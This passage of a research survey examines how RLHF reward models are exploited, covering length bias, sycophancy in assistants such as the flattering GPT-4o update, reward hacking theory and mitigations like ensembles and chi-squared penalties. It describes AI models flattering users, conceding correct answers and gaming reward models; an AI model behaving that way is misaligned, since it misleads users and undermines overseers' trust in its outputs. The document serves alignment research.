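Any scorer learns which scores to give from comparisons, whatever it reads before scoring an answer. Supporters of the third view blame those comparisons. They accept that scalar reward models take shortcuts, but argue that the shortcuts work only because they predict the labels. They conclude that developers should keep the scalar model, which takes little compute to run, and focus on improving the data.

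### How length earns reward

People often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. A long answer about a medicine may list side effects that a short one leaves out, so length helps predict which answer people preferred in the training data. But a policy trained to maximise the score can raise it by restating the question or closing with a summary, which adds words but no information.

A slight bias in the preference data can become a strong bias in the policy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that learned only this preference would score the longer answer log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, higher. The paper used a KL coefficient of 0.04. If the starting policy was equally likely to give a long answer or a short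 one, the optimal policy would favour the long one by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300 to 1. Real training stops short of that optimum, so the actual effect would be smaller.

PPO made the answers of 7-billion-parameter models longer. The average rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes supplied the labels, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal's team compared answers from before and after training that fell in the same 20-token band. Within these bands, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

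Singhal's team then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. This policy beat the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary PPO, and did slightly better than ordinary PPO on the other two datasets. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may have been biased toward long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though it gave longer text than the length reward did (141 tokens against 118). The team suspected that the KL penalty kept the policy from reaching its target length by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptive answers.

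If the data cause the bias, changing the data should remove it. The team tried discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and also tried adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the prompt is labelled better than an answer to some other prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the average correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

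| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% / 0.72 | 70% / 0.55 | 80% / 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6% / −0.13 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 73.1% / 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs | 62.5% / 0.35 | 72.6% / 0.37 | 80% / 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD the correlation remained after balancing. Mismatched pairs, which are unrelated to length, reduced the correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy. Giving the model something else to learn seems to have helped more than removing the shortcut. The best single result, however, came from balancing on Stack Exchange, where the policy wrote shorter answers than before training and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

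Later work on far more data shows the shortcut appearing early and then fading. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar reward models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using net votes as labels. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had more votes, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one did. The first figure then held steady while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' predictions tracked length more closely than the votes did, but the gap tended to shrink with more data and larger models. This is good evidence for the third view, although logarithmic progress is slow.

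Correcting a bias through the training data can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model was at chance on the concise answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. The developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove a preference for length, but this reversed the bias instead of eliminating it, and those models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

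### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

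The team tested whether human comparisons encouraged this by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on those features predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the data. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

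Sharma's team then examined the preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human and AI judgements. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user. The preference model scored the agreeable reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher in 45% of cases. The agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because the team had used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

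The same preference model selected more truthful answers when the researchers put an explicit request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation. The request would not have helped if the model had simply been unable to check the claims, so it could tell some of the falsehoods from the truth and had been giving truth too little weight. Training data can plausibly cause that kind of error.

Three years later, the link to human data looks weaker and more local. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery. They had a language model classify users' claims by validity and grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In checks, the grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus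 the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The last row matters most for flattery, and the datasets differ there. Chatbot Arena's voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of differing values. The answers also came from different models, so the gap can't all be due to the raters. Still, it suggests that a developer can avoid much of the bias towards flattery by collecting comparisons differently.

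If most users' claims are valid, raters have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong, in the same way that it can learn to reward length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend using more representative raters and reweighting the data so that the pull towards agreement isn't concentrated in cases where users are wrong.

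They also produced some flattery without human comparisons. Language-model judges graded answers against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, policies trained with the emphasised rubrics wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased wrongful agreement and sometimes reduced it.

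### Two cases from ChatGPT

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. It first blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and published a fuller account on 2 May.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

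OpenAI's account supports the claim that feedback data can favour agreeable answers, and it shows that the weight on each source matters too. It does not document a failure of a Bradley-Terry model. A thumbs-up rates one answer, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs a pair, and OpenAI does not specify how it turned the ratings into rewards or what kind of model produced the primary signal.

The episode also shows how biased data can mislead the people checking a model. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. At that stage, the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy.

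In the second case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The mentions clustered in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

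OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, or what share of individual answers received higher scores.

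The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was inactive. According to OpenAI, the rewarded style carried over to other contexts, and some of the model's outputs were then used as example answers in later fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The company found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

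Here too, OpenAI describes the reward's purpose but not its form. The reward could have come from a model trained on comparisons or from a language model following written instructions. The case fits the third view only in part, because the habit began with a reward and later spread through data.

### Keeping the scalar model and changing the data

The strongest support for the third view comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which changed little except the data. The team trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an ordinary scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them for the main models.

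The first stage of their selection relied on human annotators, who had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but made the final judgements themselves. Language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this for eight rounds, each time testing the current reward model on the human labels and searching the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to those it did poorly on. They added eight similar pairs for each one it got wrong and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. This stage produced about a million comparisons.

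The second stage used no human labour. The team kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward models from the first stage, and had language models judge the disputed ones.

The table compares the results with those of two earlier scalar models. The first column of scores averages seven benchmarks. The hard part of RM-Bench sets style against substance, and JudgeBench contains difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

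| Scalar reward model | Parameters | Seven-benchmark average | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 69.1 | 49.3 | 62.9 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70 billion | 73.8 | 54.0 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 54.8 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

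The models in the first and last rows are the same size and use the same family of base model, but their average scores differ by almost 17 points. On the hard RM-Bench items, they differ by 37 points. Evidently the scalar head did not keep the earlier model near chance on those items.

The last model in the table also beat the reasoning judges of the time on several benchmarks. It scored 83.4% on PPE Correctness, against 72.9% for the largest J1, although the two were trained on different data and from different base models. Reasoning still helped on some problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge at high reasoning effort, averaged 86.2% on JudgeBench and got every coding pair right, while the 8-billion-parameter scalar model got 78.6% of them. The scalar model did better on knowledge and maths.

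The quantity of data mattered much less than its quality. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, while training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In the first round of selection, filtering by people raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone.

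Human judgement was of limited use without help. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points, less than the variation between the subsets of data in that test. Adding notes on the task and on the qualities of a good answer raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. The same annotators labelled the data in all three conditions, so most of the improvement came from how they judged.

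### Which abilities improve with more data

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of scale alone, using models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 15 million forum votes. The models steadily improved at spotting planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point, and the loss on these tests fell as a power law at every model size. The team concluded that some of the weaknesses that policies exploit may come from too little training data.

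On questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems, the benefit of more data depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't generalise to any of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on a few, and only the largest model improved on all of them. More data therefore does little for a model too weak to recognise a correct solution.

More data did not improve predictions of people's general preferences at any model size, whether the predictions were tested against public votes, expert annotations or labels from GPT-4. This may be partly because the models came to rely less on length and formatting, which the public votes and GPT-4's labels still favoured. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more data still brought no gain.

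Training on forum votes first can also help a model learn from a smaller, more carefully labelled dataset. When the team fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 expert comparisons, starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy on RM-Bench's coding items from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 72.2% to 73.5%.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

Developers can look for a reward model's errors before a policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that does this by generating misleading answers one token at a time.

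REFORM searches for good answers that the reward model underrates by starting from a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most probable next tokens that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. It searches for bad answers that the model overrates in the same way, but with a policy trained on reversed labels and tokens that raise the score. A rewritten good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad one, and a rewritten bad answer counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one. REFORM then adds the corrected pairs to the training data and trains a new reward model on the enlarged set.

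They rewrote answers from only 5% of the original pairs, which enlarged each dataset by about a tenth. The new reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelt words in harmful answers, but not to harmful words in capitals. They were also more robust than models trained with RRM, a method that makes the dataset eight times as large.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and may be noise. In Gemini's ratings, policies trained against the new models were as harmless as before or slightly more so.

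REFORM's weak point is the labels on the new pairs. They depend on the assumption that an answer from the well-behaved policy stays good while the search lowers its score, and no person checks that it does. In checks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, the assumption usually held. Pathmanathan and Huang also accept that their method can't generate every possible failure. It searches for errors in the old reward model, and the new model will have its own errors.

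### When raters favour the shortcut

All these repairs assume that somebody can supply the right label. If raters prefer a flattering falsehood, more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce the high score that the reward model gives it.

Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected a misconception with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Unlike the Skywork annotators, they had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, which probably matters a great deal for factual claims.

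A search engine helps less in deciding how much to reassure someone who has behaved badly towards a friend. When data for such questions are curated, whoever writes the annotation guidelines decides what counts as a good answer. This may be better than using Chatbot Arena's votes, but the resulting model no longer learns only what people prefer.

Curation has not yet removed these biases, even where the right answer is clear. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Biases towards flattery and against uncertainty persisted. When a correct answer opened with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong in the same way, all five models gave a higher score to the one that expressed no doubt.

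### Answers that no dataset covered

Fein's team also tried correcting reward models without new preference data. They averaged the hidden states for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to unit length to get a direction p that roughly represents padding. They then replaced each hidden state h with h − (p · h)p. Since the score is w · h + b, this subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the score, which is the part that came from p. The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of answers, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for flattery, which no single direction captured.

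Removing one bias can bring out another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed during training.

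A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 points per unit of confidence, where each unit is one standard deviation. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, because caveats add length. If the two traits are jointly normal, KL-penalised training shifts average confidence in proportion to 0.5 − 0.5 × 1, which is zero because the reward for length offsets the reward for confidence. If the developer removes the reward for length, the shift becomes proportional to 0.5, and the policy grows more confident even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

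Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on a fixed set of answers, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. The difference appears only in the answers that the new policy writes. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the repaired model and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the policies' answers. Other traits could also serve as substitutes. The tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) also cover appeals to authority, attractive formatting, emotional tone and concrete detail.

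Supporters of the third view can reply that developers can collect comparisons on the new policy's answers and train again, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi did over four rounds with good results. But some over-optimisation remains after each round, and the gain from extra comparisons seems to grow no faster than the logarithm of their number. Careful labels, such as Skywork's, slow the decline in returns by making each comparison more useful, but they require more work from every annotator.

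## Fourth view: any learned score fails if it is optimised hard enough

Better labels and fresh comparisons reduce a reward model's errors but don't remove them all. According to the fourth view, how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores matters more than which errors remain. Enough optimisation will produce answers that the reward model overrates, whatever its output format, reasoning or training data. The argument is mostly mathematical, and real reward models only partly meet each theorem's conditions.

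### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it and the gold reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the gold reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are never worth more than any single rewarded room.

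This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to its answers. Skalse's team proved that the condition is much stricter when the policy can use any mix of probabilities. An unhackable proxy must then either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does.

The earlier example shows why, even though its proxy ranks the three answers correctly. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that gives the best answer 20% of the time and the worst 80% of the time raises the average proxy reward to 2 but lowers the average gold reward to 0.4. To rule out every such switch on this prompt, the proxy would have to equal the gold reward times a positive constant, plus another constant.

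Full optimisation does no harm in this example, because both rewards favour the same answer. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that training would never encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but that policy's existence is enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable.

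Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. The proxy must correlate with the gold reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less gold reward than the starting policy. The three-answer proxy is not hackable under this definition. Skalse's theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but whether a particular reward model fails depends on how large its errors are and where they occur.

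### Low average error, bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied how a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with high regret, one that falls far short of the best available gold reward. They proved that a low enough error ensures low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret.

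Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers contains a convincing fabrication. The reward model overrates these answers by 5 points and scores all the others perfectly. Its mean squared error is only 0.0025 (25/10,000), and a test set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no fabrications. If the extra 5 points rank a fabrication above every other answer, best-of-n sampling picks one whenever one appears. That happens 0.16% of the time with 16 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

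Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit of this kind for every method that selects answers using a reward model. It depends on the mean squared error ε², measured on the starting policy's answers, and on a quantity C, called coverage. C is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over the answers of a better policy π\*. If π\* always gives an answer that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. For any method, there are cases in which the result falls short of π\* by at least

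¼ · √(C · ε²)

With the error above, this is 0.125 points when C is 100 and 1.25 points when C is 10,000, so the same reward model is less reliable for finding rarer answers. More computation doesn't help, because the reward model lacks the information to tell a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one.

### Light tails and heavy tails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy away from such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that how well it works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

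When V and X are light-tailed and independent, optimising the proxy reward raises the gold reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp((V + X)/β), which splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Each factor affects only one of the two quantities, so both averages rise. If V and X follow normal distributions with variances σ²ᵥ and σ²ₓ, the average gold reward rises by σ²ᵥ/β and the average error by σ²ₓ/β. With both variances equal to 1 and β at 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points, of which 2 are gold reward. Halving β doubles both gains. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that the gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound.

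When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the proxy reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A policy can raise this probability to 10/t by giving answers with errors above t more often, while keeping relative probabilities the same among those answers and among the rest. The average error above t is 1.5t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15 points whatever t is, while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows.

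| Errors above | Starting probability | New probability | Rise in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

For comparison, if the proxy reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.0003 could raise it by at most 0.024. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the gold reward in the table doesn't change. A policy that favoured still larger errors could raise the proxy reward without limit while keeping the KL close to zero. Kwa's team call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the term means only that the policy ends up no better than it started.

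The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa's team also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search found texts that the larger model scored highly, but they were so improbable that producing the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

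Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why gold rewards fell in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A more likely reason is that errors and quality aren't independent, as Kwa and colleagues also suspect. Length, for example, correlates with quality only up to a point. If V and X were jointly normal, the gold reward would keep moving in whichever direction it started, however strongly the two were correlated. For the gold reward to rise and then fall, the relationship between V and X has to change as scores rise.

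### Stronger optimisers

If the danger is the policy's ability to find high scores, more capable policies should do worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports this pattern in nine set-ups where reinforcement learning agents had flawed rewards. More capable agents, in most tests larger models, tended to earn less true reward, even though the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. In four set-ups the true reward dropped suddenly at some threshold, so earlier results gave no warning. Gao's team saw no such effect when they compared language-model policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of task.

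A small error in the learned reward can also lead to a policy that performs badly under the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a simple example in which the reward slightly confuses a means with an end. Human comparisons could easily contain the same confusion. For example, raters may prefer answers with citations because citations usually accompany accuracy, but a policy can add citations to inaccurate answers.

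The most pessimistic theorem comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. It concerns an agent that knows its environment perfectly and fully maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold that a random, ignorant policy would meet. A very capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than a random policy because it can change much of its environment, whereas random behaviour is mostly harmless because it achieves nothing.

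They conclude that a proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these averages. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises further above what an agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. D is divided by a because the reward must identify alternative safe outcomes in case some are unattainable. If each safe outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the reward has to identify about a million of them.

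Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary reward gives about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least that many comparisons. That is feasible, since the main Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million, but meeting the minimum doesn't make a reward safe. The conclusion that safe rewards are impractical relies on much more extreme numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund's team suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

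The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. A reward model that learned to recognise correct arithmetic would violate this assumption, because the skill applies to many answers. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The theorem is therefore more relevant to powerful agents that act in the world than to a chatbot whose answers a reward model grades one at a time.

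The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the developer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than an ignorant policy, though the right amount is hard to find.

### Ensembles

One way to limit the damage is to train several reward models and treat an answer's score as less reliable when the models score it differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in Gao's design with five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the examples.

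Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The averages are 2 and 2.6, so averaging picks the second answer because of a single model's error. Taking the lowest score gives 2 and 1, which picks the first. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance of the second answer's scores is 10.24, so with a multiple of 0.5 its reward drops from 2.6 to −2.5.

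With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles produced up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, the advantage rose to about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, while plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

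Five reward models need roughly five times the memory and computation of one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a way to estimate the uncertainty of a single trained model with less memory and computation.

A more basic problem is that an ensemble detects only the errors that its members don't share. If the labels favour long answers, all five models learn to favour them, and their agreement looks like confidence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even their members had errors in common. The noisy labels in the five-model experiment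 were wrong at random, which is the kind of error that ensembles handle best.

### Penalties for rare answers

Another approach is to replace the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which penalises rare answers more heavily. It is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the starting policy's answers, so it squares the ratio of probabilities where KL takes a logarithm. In the heavy-tailed table above, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 between the top and bottom rows, while χ² rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

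Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, whose paper is called *Correlated Proxies*, showed that χ² can provide the guarantee that KL lacks. Measure both rewards in standard deviations on the starting policy's answers, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the gold reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of that error by more than √χ². It follows that

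gold gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 6.25, the gold reward rises by at least 0.625 standard deviations. If χ² reaches 25 for the same proxy gain, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees an increase. The argument assumes that both rewards have finite variance, so it fails for errors with extremely heavy tails.

Laidlaw's team also changed what the penalty compares. For an agent that acts over many steps, their penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state, rather than the choices they make within each state. Slightly different choices can add up to a very different course of action. Kwa and colleagues point out that this second change doesn't fix the problem with KL by itself, because their result also applies to state visits.

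Huang and colleagues improved on best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism, which samples answers from the starting policy and accepts or rejects them so that the result approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty. The coverage C in their lower bound equals 1 + χ² for the policy being compared, so the penalty limits C, the quantity that makes errors harmful.

The two penalties lead to very different policies. Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability grows with the exponential of its score. Under a penalty of β/2 times χ², it grows only in a straight line:

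π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, r(y) − c) / β

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Return to the fabrication that appears once in 10,000 answers, and suppose the reward model scores it 5 and everything else 0. With β at 0.5, the KL-penalised policy gives the fabrication 69% of the time, and the χ²-penalised policy 0.1% of the time. The two values of β aren't strictly comparable, but no choice of β turns a straight line into an exponential.

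This caution applies equally to a rare answer that really is 5 points better. A developer who adopts it gives up some excellent answers to avoid fabrications, which is worthwhile only if the reward model's highest scores are often wrong.

Huang's team proved that best-of-n can match the best achievable regret only when n is well chosen and the starting policy meets a strict condition for covering good answers, and that it gets worse when n is too large. Their own pessimistic method achieves the best possible regret in their framework and does not get worse as n grows. On school maths problems, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy rose and levelled off. The developer still has to choose how strong the penalty should be.

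### Coarser scores

A reward model that gives every answer a different score also rewards differences that don't matter, which Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. For example, if a question asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles. An early Skywork reward model scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

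GRPO can amplify the problem because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If eight equally good answers have scores that differ by no more than 0.01, the division turns those gaps into full-sized rewards and penalties. The policy then learns whatever trait produced the gaps.

Viswanathan's team group together answers whose scores are too close to separate. They run the reward model four times on each answer, switching off a random 2% of its internal connections each time, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. They put answers in the same group if their true scores are probably within a set distance of each other, then give each group a whole number according to its rank. This adds about 15% to training time and needs no new reward model.

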